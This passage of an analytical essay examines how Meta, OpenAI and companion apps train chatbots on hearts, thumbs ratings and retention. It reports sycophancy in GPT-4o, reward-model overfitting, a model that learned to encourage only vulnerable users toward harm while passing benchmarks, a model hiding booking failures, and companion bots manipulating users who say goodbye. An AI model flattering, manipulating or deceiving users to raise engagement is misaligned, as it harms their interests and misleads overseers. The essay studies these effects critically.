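The true effect could also be zero, because the regression compares different people. Imagine 1,000 new users, of whom 100 are fond of chatbots in general. These 100 leave hearts, and 50% of them return. The other 900 never leave hearts, and 20% of them return, so hearts predict retention very well. But if a warmer tone doubles the number of hearts the enthusiasts leave, overall retention can stay at 23%, because nobody has gained a new reason to come back. Controlling for the number of prompts removes some of this problem, since enthusiasts probably write more on the first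 day, but not all of it.

Meta had dealt with a similar problem in Instagram's notifications. A system that chooses whom to notify by predicting clicks will pick many people who were about to open the app anyway. Meta (2022) describes replacing such predictions with estimates of how much difference each notification makes. Instagram then sent substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement.

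Another difficulty is that the regression describes hearts people gave to a chatbot that had not been trained to earn them. Once hearts become the reward, training favours whatever earns them most easily, which may have little to do with why satisfied users gave them before.

### What the assistant learned

The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a reply a heart, using a million replies, 100,000 of which had received one. The model scores a reply that earned a heart above one that didn't about 85% of the time. But it is poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it penalises some appropriate refusals.

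Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a 0.95 correlation with the change in hearts in live tests. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using the score to check new versions before release, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. But Meta hadn't trained any of those ten versions directly for hearts, so the correlation is weak evidence of what happens when training pushes the score up.

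The researchers trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, as judged by reward models trained on annotators' preferences. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
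| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 37% for the larger rise and about 1% to 19% for the smaller one. These intervals treat every prompt as independent. Since one user can leave many hearts, the real uncertainty is probably greater.

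The reward model had predicted rises of about 18% and 33%, so it remained a fairly good guide to hearts. Helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, according to Han and colleagues, but these percentages mean little because the score's zero point is arbitrary. Differences in points are easier to interpret. Under the standard formula for training reward models, an annotator prefers a reply that scores $d$ points higher than another with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$. With a gap of 0.25 points, annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive version's roughly 56% of the time. For the moderate version the figure is 52%, which few users would notice.

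Most visibly, replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The chatbot also began to end conversations without being asked. In one example, a user had just said hello, and the chatbot replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. In another, a user typed gibberish several times and got a new farewell each time.

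Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model couldn't distinguish hearts given because the user liked the farewell from hearts given because the conversation was ending. Chai's continuation label, by contrast, is biased against farewells.

Messages containing "bye" account for little of the rise in hearts. Per million replies, the aggressive version produced about 21,000 more of them than the baseline. If each was still twice as likely as an average reply to earn a heart, they would account for only about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone or from farewells that don't use the word. Deleting every unnecessary "bye" would therefore leave most of the effect, and it is harder to say whether the remaining cheerfulness is a fault.

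Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, which probably shortened conversations. Meta had picked hearts partly because they predicted retention, but the way it trained for them may have reduced use. Han and colleagues don't report conversation length or retention for any of the three versions.

Asking fewer questions would suit the tenant whose letter is finished, but it is less suitable for someone who has just said their day is going badly. In such a case, the reward model gave a higher score to a reply that moved on to a list of support services than to one that ended by asking what was on the user's mind.

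The researchers limited the problem by giving hearts a lower weight. They suggest it would be better to count hearts only when a reply already scores highly for helpfulness. With a simple weighted sum, enough hearts can make up for a low helpfulness score.

### Fifteen versions of a character chatbot

Meta's other project concerns the characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues report on 15 versions of the underlying model, starting from Llama 3.1, one of Meta's own language models. Meta tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight between August 2024 and March 2025. Each version went through roughly the same cycle:

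1. Meta collects conversations with the current version. Software removes those that fail privacy or safety checks, discards near-duplicates, and limits any single character to 3% of the data.
2. Annotators read a character's description and the conversation so far, then rank possible replies by how engaging they are. They also mark needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies.
3. The researchers train reward models on these rankings. Other models predict what users will do, such as writing again within ten minutes or leaving a thumbs-up.
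4. The researchers generate several replies to real users' messages, keep the best if it scores highly enough, and train the chatbot to imitate it. Reinforcement learning then raises the score further.
5. In an A/B test lasting seven days, about 10% of users get the new version and another 10% keep the old one. Meta compares engagement breadth and depth, meaning how regularly people use the chatbot and how much the active ones use it.

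Usage is thus the measure of the result, while most of the reward comes from annotators' preferences. The two are related because annotators rank replies by how engaging they find them. Annotators also disagree a good deal. Reward models picked the preferred reply about 71% to 73% of the time on comparisons where three annotators all agreed, but only about 60% of the time on ordinary comparisons judged by one annotator.

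Nie and colleagues kept predictions of users' behaviour out of reinforcement learning because they found several biases in them. People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so training on it would encourage flattery. Nearly the same bias led Meta AI to say "bye". Users also rarely reward a clarifying question, even when it leads to a better answer later. And because some activities attract more positive reactions than others, a model can predict reactions well by recognising an activity, such as romantic role-play, without assessing the reply. The researchers used two of these predictions, continued conversation and thumbs-up, only to help choose replies for the chatbot to imitate.

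### Version 12 and the limits of the reward model

According to the paper, seven of the eight public versions raised both breadth and depth. Its detailed results show that only six did, because breadth fell slightly for version 8 and depth fell for version 12, though version 8's fall is well within the margin of error. The table covers the versions with the largest changes and the one that failed. The win rate is how often a reward model rates the new version's reply above the old one's. Meta calculated it for conversations with users and for internal conversations in which its staff and contractors tested the chatbot.

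| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users | Win rate, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 4.0 | 68.1% | 57.3% |

Version 12 got the highest reward model scores of any version on users' conversations, but people used it less. A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, so its scores are reliable only for replies similar to those it has seen. Strong optimisation finds unusual replies that the reward model overrates, which is a form of overfitting. In version 12, the overfitting was visible on internal conversations, where the reward model scored the old version higher.

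Nie and colleagues concluded that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. They write that versions 13 to 15 kept to this limit, but version 14 exceeded it on users' conversations and had the largest rise in breadth of any version. Version 11 also exceeded it. The gap between the two win rates was 27 points for version 12 and 11 points for version 14. This gap looks like a better warning sign, though a single failure is little evidence for any rule.

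Reward models also go out of date. One trained on data up to mid-November 2024 agreed with annotators on only 55% of the live-chat comparisons in a batch from late December, when chance alone would give 50%. Adding the new batch to its training raised this to 67%. Training on prompts from the latest version's conversations also increased depth by 10.6% compared with prompts from earlier versions. A company that wants to keep raising engagement this way has to keep collecting new conversations.

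### What seven days can show

Because Meta assigned users at random, the tests are good evidence that the new versions changed how much people used the chatbot that week, but they can't show whether the change lasted. Some of the gains came from features that may have appealed to people partly because they were new. Adding pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7%, and in version 10 the chatbot also began sending pictures unprompted. People may tire of these after a month, or they may come to like them more. Meta replaced each version after three to six weeks, too soon in some cases to measure day-30 retention on the live product.

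*Analytics at Meta* (2023) describes a Facebook test in which some users received only a few notifications. Their usage fell at first, and Meta would have rejected the change if it had judged the test on usage after one week. But Meta kept the experiment running for a year, and usage slowly recovered and ended up higher than before. Users were also more satisfied.

Harm such as the gradual loss of friends can take just as long to appear. The seven-day tests also don't measure how much the gains add up to. Multiplying the eight public versions' changes in depth gives a rise of about 74% in roughly seven months, enough to take someone from 100 messages a week to 174. This is a rough upper estimate, because early enthusiasm may fade and each test compared a new version only with the one before. But a rise that large is enough to matter to a person's life, and the tests can't determine how much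 of it is real.

Depth is also an average, so a few people could raise it. Suppose that of 100 active users, 95 send 20 messages a week and five send 400. If the five go up to about 550 and nobody else changes, depth rises by 19.4%, as in version 13. It would rise by the same amount if everyone sent 19.4% more messages. That would probably be harmless, but a rise only among the heaviest users could mean that they are becoming dependent. Nie and colleagues don't break their results down by how much people already used the chatbot, although Meta must have had the data.

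### Safeguards for the metric and for users

Nie and colleagues name well-being as one of the purposes of the characters, along with entertainment and social connection, but they measure neither well-being nor dependence. They do track, among other things, whether replies contain lists or emojis, whether the tone is preachy, and how well the model does at school mathematics. The share of the chatbot's replies with positive sentiment, which doesn't measure how users felt, rose from 47% in the first version to 63% in the eighth.

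The project uses automatic classifiers to check new characters, users' messages and the chatbot's replies, and to block those that break safety rules. People review borderline or reported characters, and each new model has to pass automated tests and resist deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. These checks can catch a character that encourages self-harm, which Chai's early safeguards did not reliably do.

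However, they look for unsafe content, so they would miss someone who spends six hours a day with a kind and harmless character. The safeguards against overfitting instead look for patterns across thousands of replies. Meta compares separate reward models, watches for sudden rises in emojis or stock phrases, and investigates suspiciously high scores. It could investigate a suspicious rise in one person's usage the same way. The methods are easy to adapt, but a company would have to decide that a rise in engagement can be bad even when it is measured correctly.

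### Characters that write first

In July 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was working on chatbot characters that send users unprompted follow-up messages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025). The details came from guidelines at Alignerr, a data-labelling firm where the work was called Project Omni. According to the guidelines, the project would "provide value for users" and help improve "re-engagement and user retention", as Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* recounts. In the guidelines' example, a film-themed character says it hopes the user is having a harmonious day, asks whether they have discovered any new soundtracks, and offers suggestions for their next movie night.

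Under the guidelines, a character could write first only to someone who had sent it at least five messages within 14 days, according to The Decoder. If the person ignored the follow-up, the character could not send another. It also had to stay positive and avoid sensitive topics that the user hadn't raised. Meta had reason for caution. heise online's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request* reports that the company switched off an earlier set of characters at the start of 2025, after a controversy in which some people found that they couldn't block them.

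These rules would prevent endless nagging, and many people would welcome a message about a film they had mentioned. But the five-message threshold is low enough to include someone who asked a few questions, got what they needed and left. It would also include the widower, if he has decided to stop talking to his chatbot at night. The chatbot would contact him because he had been away, and a single message from a character he is attached to may be enough to bring him back.

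Engadget points to a commercial incentive, as Meta expected its generative AI products to bring in $2 billion to $3 billion in 2025 and as much as $1.4 trillion by 2035, which would require people to use them regularly. The feature was still a test at the time, and the reports include no results.

Messages like these also make retention harder to interpret. Someone who answers one has done much less than someone who comes back unprompted, but both count as active. To distinguish them, Meta would have to record which visits followed a message and compare users who receive messages with a randomly chosen group who don't.

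## OpenAI: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Like Meta, OpenAI has trained its assistant on users' reactions to single replies. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within days it withdrew the update for sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

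That was OpenAI's second account. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out a few days earlier and attributed the sycophancy to giving short-term feedback too much weight. The second describes the training in more detail. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to the chatbot's memory.

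Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how separate tests can miss this. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.20 points higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, and the thumbs signal and another change each add 0.12 to the flattering reply's score. The honest reply still scores 0.08 higher with either change alone, but the flattering reply scores 0.04 higher with both.

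OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and there was at least one other possible cause. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), an OpenAI model designer said that the update had launched with a system message (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) that had unintended effects. OpenAI changed that message late on the Sunday night as its first fix. The thumbs signal probably contributed, but it's hard to say how much without comparing models trained with and without it. Georgetown Law noted that by July 2025 OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes, with no technical details or independent verification.

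### Why the checks failed

Before release, the update did well on automatic tests of ability and behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said it felt slightly off, mainly because of its tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh these good results against a few testers' impressions. It decided to release the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

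The A/B test was a poor check on this change because it measured some of what the training had rewarded. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two responses, and usage patterns. A model trained to earn more thumbs-ups should get more of them in the test, whether through better answers or through flattery.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to test some updates on volunteers first. It also said it would block releases over problems with deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good. This last promise matters most, because it would have let the testers' doubts stop the April release. But it depends on staff being willing, as they weren't in April, to hold back a version that users seem to prefer.

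### The version called HH

OpenAI's accounts say little about return visits. Retention plays a larger part in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to the report, engineers made many candidates for the April update and A/B tested the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

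By then, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users with over-the-top language, but OpenAI released it anyway. Users complained immediately. One of them had asked about a café for soggy cereal, and ChatGPT had replied that the idea had potential.

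The rollback didn't remove the problem. OpenAI went back to a March version, GG, to keep its gains in maths, science and coding. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The version OpenAI withdrew, HH, was available for only a few days, so if the chatbot's agreeableness contributed to crises that built up over weeks, that contribution came mostly from versions OpenAI didn't withdraw.

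### A/B tests as selection

Choosing HH because more people came back to it is a kind of training on retention, even if retention was never a reward during training. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the model gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ and receives a reward $r$ of 1 or 0. Its parameters $\theta$ then change as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

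Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of that answer, the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ points in the direction that makes it more likely, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. When the reward is 0, nothing changes. In an A/B test, engineers propose a change $\Delta$ to the whole model and keep it only if the metric goes up:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + r\,\Delta,$$

where $r$ is 1 if the new version wins and 0 if it loses.

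A/B tests and thumbs ratings differ mainly in how much information they supply. A test between two versions answers one yes-or-no question, so it supplies at most one bit. Picking the best of five supplies at most $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If each was picked from five candidates, all the tests together supplied fewer than 12 bits, so GPT-4o can't have learned how to flatter people from A/B tests. A million thumbs ratings could supply up to a million bits.

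But once training has produced a flattering model, selecting it takes very little information. Suppose a company picks the best of five candidates on retention, and flattery has a correlation of 0.3 with retention across candidates. If both are roughly normally distributed, the chosen model will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean in retention and 0.3 × 1.16, or about 0.35, standard deviations above the mean in flattery. After five such rounds, flattery will have risen by about 1.7 standard deviations, provided that each new set of candidates varies as much as the last. The company could prevent most of this drift by testing for sycophancy first and letting only the candidates that pass into the A/B test.

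OpenAI also had much richer information about what users liked. ChatGPT sometimes shows two responses and asks which is better, and it did so millions of times a day, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. People involved in the training said that GPT-4o was popular largely because OpenAI had trained it on these choices, a method known internally as "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily in this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. Users may still benefit from a more pleasant manner, even if the answers are no better.

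### Whether flattery brings people back

HH differed from earlier versions in many ways, including its memory, so its success with returning users doesn't prove that they came back for the flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of flattery in three experiments with 2,405 Americans.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from an online forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a response that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o with one of two sets of instructions, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) quote in an earlier version of the paper. One set told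 it to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other told it to treat them as the opposite.

The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic response compared with the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
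| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Likelihood of asking the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also rated the sycophantic responses as better and trusted their source more. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received sycophantic responses apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Neither a warmer or more neutral tone nor being told that the response came from a human made a significant difference to how people judged the conflict.

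The third row comes closest to measuring retention, but it records only the intentions people stated right after a single exchange. Someone who says they will use a chatbot again may forget about it by the next week. These experiments isolated the cause of those intentions, which the HH test couldn't do for the real visits it apparently measured. Together they make it likely that flattery can raise return visits, but they don't show by how much.

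The experiments also had no neutral condition. A chatbot that condemns everything a person did is unpleasant to talk to, so part of the gap could come from people avoiding the critical version. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took neutral responses as approval, which makes a neutral condition hard to build. In the third experiment, the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts and nobody established who was right, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may not have owed an apology.

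Even so, the study shows why user ratings are a weak defence against sycophancy. Participants called the sycophantic chatbot objective or fair about as often as the critical one. The person most likely to suffer when a user doesn't apologise, such as a sister or a flatmate, isn't the one who rates the chatbot or uses it again.

The problem extended beyond the update that OpenAI withdrew. Cheng and colleagues compared 11 leading models of the time with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. When forum members had blamed the person asking, the models took that person's side 51% of the time. One of the models was a GPT-4o version from November 2024, five months before the withdrawn update.

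### Harm to a few users

In those experiments, the same instructions applied to everyone in a group. A model trained on feedback can also learn to treat users differently, as *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed with simulated users before the GPT-4o episode.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained for safety. The model answered simulated users, another language model supplied the users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the first model on those ratings. They repeated this several times. In one setting, users talked to the chatbot as they would to a therapist, and some wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again. The researchers made 2% of the users vulnerable, meaning that they would reward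 such encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. After training, the model encouraged the vulnerable users and continued to give the others appropriate advice.

A hypothetical example shows why training leads to this result. Suppose vulnerable users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of sound advice 50% of the time, while other users approve of encouragement 10% of the time and of sound advice 70% of the time.

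| What the model does | Approval from the vulnerable 2% | Approval from the other 98% | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 50% | 70% | 69.6% |
| Encourages everyone | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the vulnerable | 90% | 70% | 70.4% |

The third policy scores highest, so training moves towards it if the conversation contains any clue about which users are vulnerable. In the main experiment, users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the results held without that hint. A company looking only at average approval would see a rise of 0.8 points and might release the new version as a small improvement.

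Standard tests may not reveal the harmful behaviour. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, because their general prompts don't contain the clues that trigger it. Reading conversations at random is also slow, since at that rate a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including no vulnerable user. A better test would be to give the model the same request from users with different backgrounds and compare its answers, as Williams and colleagues did.

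They also tried to prevent the behaviour. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, up to three-quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in a setting where the chatbot tried to book travel and the booking system failed, the filter led the chatbot to learn to talk users out of the trip instead of telling them that the booking had gone through.

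This evidence concerns approval of one or two replies, not retention, and no real person took part. Nobody knows whether 2% of ChatGPT's users would reward harmful encouragement. The experiments do show that a model can find and exploit a small group without anyone intending it. We can only infer whether the same would happen if the reward were return visits. When the researchers tried to train over longer conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. Better methods may remove that obstacle, and a chatbot that remembers past conversations has more information for identifying such a group. If people like the widower return more often when a chatbot acts attached to them, and most others find this off-putting, a chatbot would get the highest average retention by acting attached only to people like him.

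### Return visits as a measure of success

In the August 2025 statement where it said it preferred return visits to time spent, OpenAI also made the commercial argument that people whom ChatGPT helps will want it to do more for them and will keep subscribing. It said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, instead of whether people liked an answer at the time. ChatGPT began suggesting breaks during long sessions the day OpenAI published the statement.

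More people came back to HH daily, yet OpenAI itself judged it to be worse, which weakens the case for counting return visits. OpenAI could reply that people would have tired of the flattery in a longer test. The public complaints give this some support, but the company withdrew HH too quickly for anyone to find out.

Commercial pressure on the metric increased that autumn. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August, was less validating, and some users missed GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". The goals in an accompanying memo included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

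A company can reach such a goal by attracting new users or by getting existing ones to come more often. If the average user is active four days a week, a rise to 4.2 days is enough. The goal is narrower than the August statement, which counted weekly or monthly returns as evidence of usefulness. The tenant who returns once a month to write a letter adds a thirtieth as much to the daily figure as someone who opens ChatGPT every day.

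*What OpenAI's code red will accomplish* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Altman told employees in December that it was a critical time for ChatGPT, and that OpenAI delayed its advertising plans to work on the product itself. The next month, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a test of advertisements for American adults who use the free version or the $8-a-month subscription. Its principles stated that advertisements wouldn't influence answers and that "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". OpenAI also said it would put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

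The pledge covers time but not return visits, so it is compatible with a target for daily users. OpenAI also had a goal of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. It missed that goal, and the rate at which subscribers left remained a problem, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

By the end of August 2026, ChatGPT had passed a billion weekly users and its advertisements were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is about a dollar a year per weekly user, although many of them see no advertisements. The cheapest subscription costs $96 a year in the United States, so a subscriber who stays is still worth far more to OpenAI than a typical free user who sees advertisements.

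Most advertisers now pay for clicks or bid for outcomes such as purchases, which gives some support to the pledge about time. Two minutes spent choosing a suitcase might earn more from advertisements than an hour of conversation about loneliness, because OpenAI said it would keep advertisements away from mental health topics. This gives OpenAI an incentive to have people open ChatGPT whenever they are thinking of buying something.

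OpenAI says its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience stayed strong as it introduced advertising to more countries, but it gives no figures and doesn't explain how it measures trust. If it asks users, their answers would be hard to interpret, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments put more trust in the chatbot that told them they were right.

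## Companion apps that discourage users from leaving

Usage logs show when a session ended, but rarely whether the user had meant to stop earlier. Companion chatbots are a partial exception, because some people say goodbye before closing the app. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found a farewell in 23% of conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot and in about 12% of conversations in two other collections. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

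When a user says goodbye to a companion app, the company learns that they want to leave. If the company wants longer sessions, it has a reason to make the app reply in a way that keeps the user talking.

### What six apps replied

De Freitas and colleagues audited PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. In 200 conversations per app, the language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the chatbot before sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers independently judged whether each reply to the farewell was manipulative, and they nearly always agreed.

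The researchers counted 59% of replies as manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI, 13.5% on Chai and none on Flourish. The study's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%.

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The shares below add up to more than 100% because some replies combined two.

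- **Premature exit** (34%) suggests that the user is going too soon, as in "You're leaving already?"
- **Emotional neglect** (21%) implies that leaving hurts the chatbot, as in "I exist solely for you, remember?"
- **Emotional pressure to respond** (20%) presses the user with questions.
- **Fear of missing out** (16%) hints at something worth staying for, as in "before you go, I want to say one more thing."
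- **Coercive restraint** (13%) has the character stop the user from going, for instance by grabbing their arm.
- **Ignoring the goodbye** (3%) carries on as if the user hadn't sent it.

Some of these replies are ordinary politeness. A host who says "leaving already?" usually isn't manipulating anyone, and two coders can agree on what counts as manipulation when other people would disagree with them. But even excluding all the premature-exit replies, about a quarter of goodbyes to the five apps drew one of the other tactics. The conversations were also very short, and a language model played the user, so the rates may differ for people who have used an app for months.

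### How long people stayed, and why

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers built a companion called Jessie on GPT-4 and had 1,161 American adults chat with it for 15 minutes. Participants then said goodbye, and Jessie answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. After that, participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

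In a separate experiment, 1,137 people imagined using a companion app and read one goodbye message and the app's reply. They then rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale from 0 to 100. The comparison reply here was "Okay. That's all for now".

| Reply to the goodbye | Time stayed afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
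| Ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Coercive restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer. After the "one more thing" reply, they sent about 16 times as many messages as after an ordinary farewell. That ratio is so large mainly because hardly anyone writes again after an ordinary farewell. People also had to send at least one more message to find out what the "one more thing" was. The extra time was less than a minute and a half.

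De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they had felt when the reply arrived. Curiosity explained part of the extra time after the "one more thing" reply. Anger was associated with more messages under every tactic, but not with more time, which fits people writing a quick retort and leaving. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effects. Because these feelings were self-reported and not randomly assigned, this analysis is weaker evidence than the results in the table.

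A further experiment with 1,160 people supports the finding on enjoyment. The "one more thing" reply raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100, but enjoyment was about 57 with or without it. The reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on an established attachment.

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In three-quarters of them the user repeated that they were leaving, and 43% of users were polite about it. One told Jessie, "You take care of yourself too". Others wrote things like "Are you threatening me?" All of these messages count as engagement. Chai's continuation label, which was biased against farewells, would often have marked "one more thing" as a good reply.

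### Longer sessions and lost users

Session length and retention can move in opposite directions. The clearest example is emotional neglect, which kept people for an extra 26 seconds but raised their intention to quit by 24 points.

Suppose that sessions on an app last 20 minutes on average and that 23% of them include a goodbye, as on Cleverbot. Answering every goodbye with "I exist solely for you" would add about 6 seconds, or 0.5%, to the average session. An A/B test large enough to detect this difference would favour the change, so a company that looked only at session length would adopt it. But total usage would fall if more than one user in 200 quit because of the reply.

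Measuring retention would not reveal every tactic, though. People stayed longest after the "one more thing" reply, and their intention to quit was no higher than after the neutral reply. In the same example, it would add 19 seconds, or 1.6%, to the average session, more than four times the percentage gain in time that Kuaishou reported for SWIM. A company that tested for both session length and retention would therefore probably drop the begging and arm-grabbing replies and keep the "one more thing" reply. Users would be better off, but they would still be staying longer without enjoying it more.

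Users appear to resist tactics they find crude. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, reports De Freitas' finding that guilt and coercion prolong conversations less than fear of missing out, and suggests that people become guarded when they notice coercion. A later HBS AI Institute summary of the research adds that curiosity is less effective at keeping people in a conversation when they suspect the app is trying to manipulate them. If so, cliffhangers may lose their effect when users hear them repeatedly.

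The figures on quitting also reflect only what people said they would do, and those people had no attachment to the imaginary app. Someone like the widower may find it much harder to leave a chatbot that claims to need him. For such users, emotional neglect could raise retention as well as session length, and an average over all users would hide this if enough of the others left in irritation. Nobody has published a test that follows real users for a month after replies like these.

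### Designed, learned or prompted

De Freitas and colleagues describe the tactics as part of the apps' design, but they leave open whether the replies come from training, from developers' instructions or from something nobody intended. The example of Flourish shows only that a companion app can operate without these tactics.

One likely source of this behaviour is the character prompt, the description of whom the model should play. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters shown on the screen, many of which are written by users. A model that plays a jealous boyfriend well will object when the user leaves. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots. One had tried to break up with a character that another user had based on a mentally ill man in a novel, and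 it threatened to kill itself if she left. Chen and Hiniker also attribute such behaviour to design, but they didn't test what caused it, and in this case the novel is enough to explain the threat.

Even when users write the prompts for characters, the company still has influence because it decides which characters to show. If it ranks characters by how much people talk to them, clingy ones may rise to the top even if no one at the company wrote a clingy line. One person in a study of Reddit posts fell in love with a character called "Clingy GF", which Character.AI had recommended.

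Chai has said openly that it trained its chatbot to make sessions less likely to end, yet in the audit it had the lowest rate of discouraging users from leaving among the five commercial companion apps. Training on engagement may still encourage this behavior, since the apps also differ in their characters and underlying models. But nobody can infer a company's training goal from how its chatbot says goodbye.

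A company could run a small experiment to find out whether engagement training or the character prompt makes its app discourage users from leaving. It would write one neutral character and one possessive character, run both on the model before and after engagement training, and send each version a few hundred goodbyes. If the neutral character starts to cling only after training, the training caused the behavior. If only the possessive character clings, and does so equally before and after, the prompt is responsible. Whatever the cause, a company that knows about these replies and leaves them in place is choosing to keep them.

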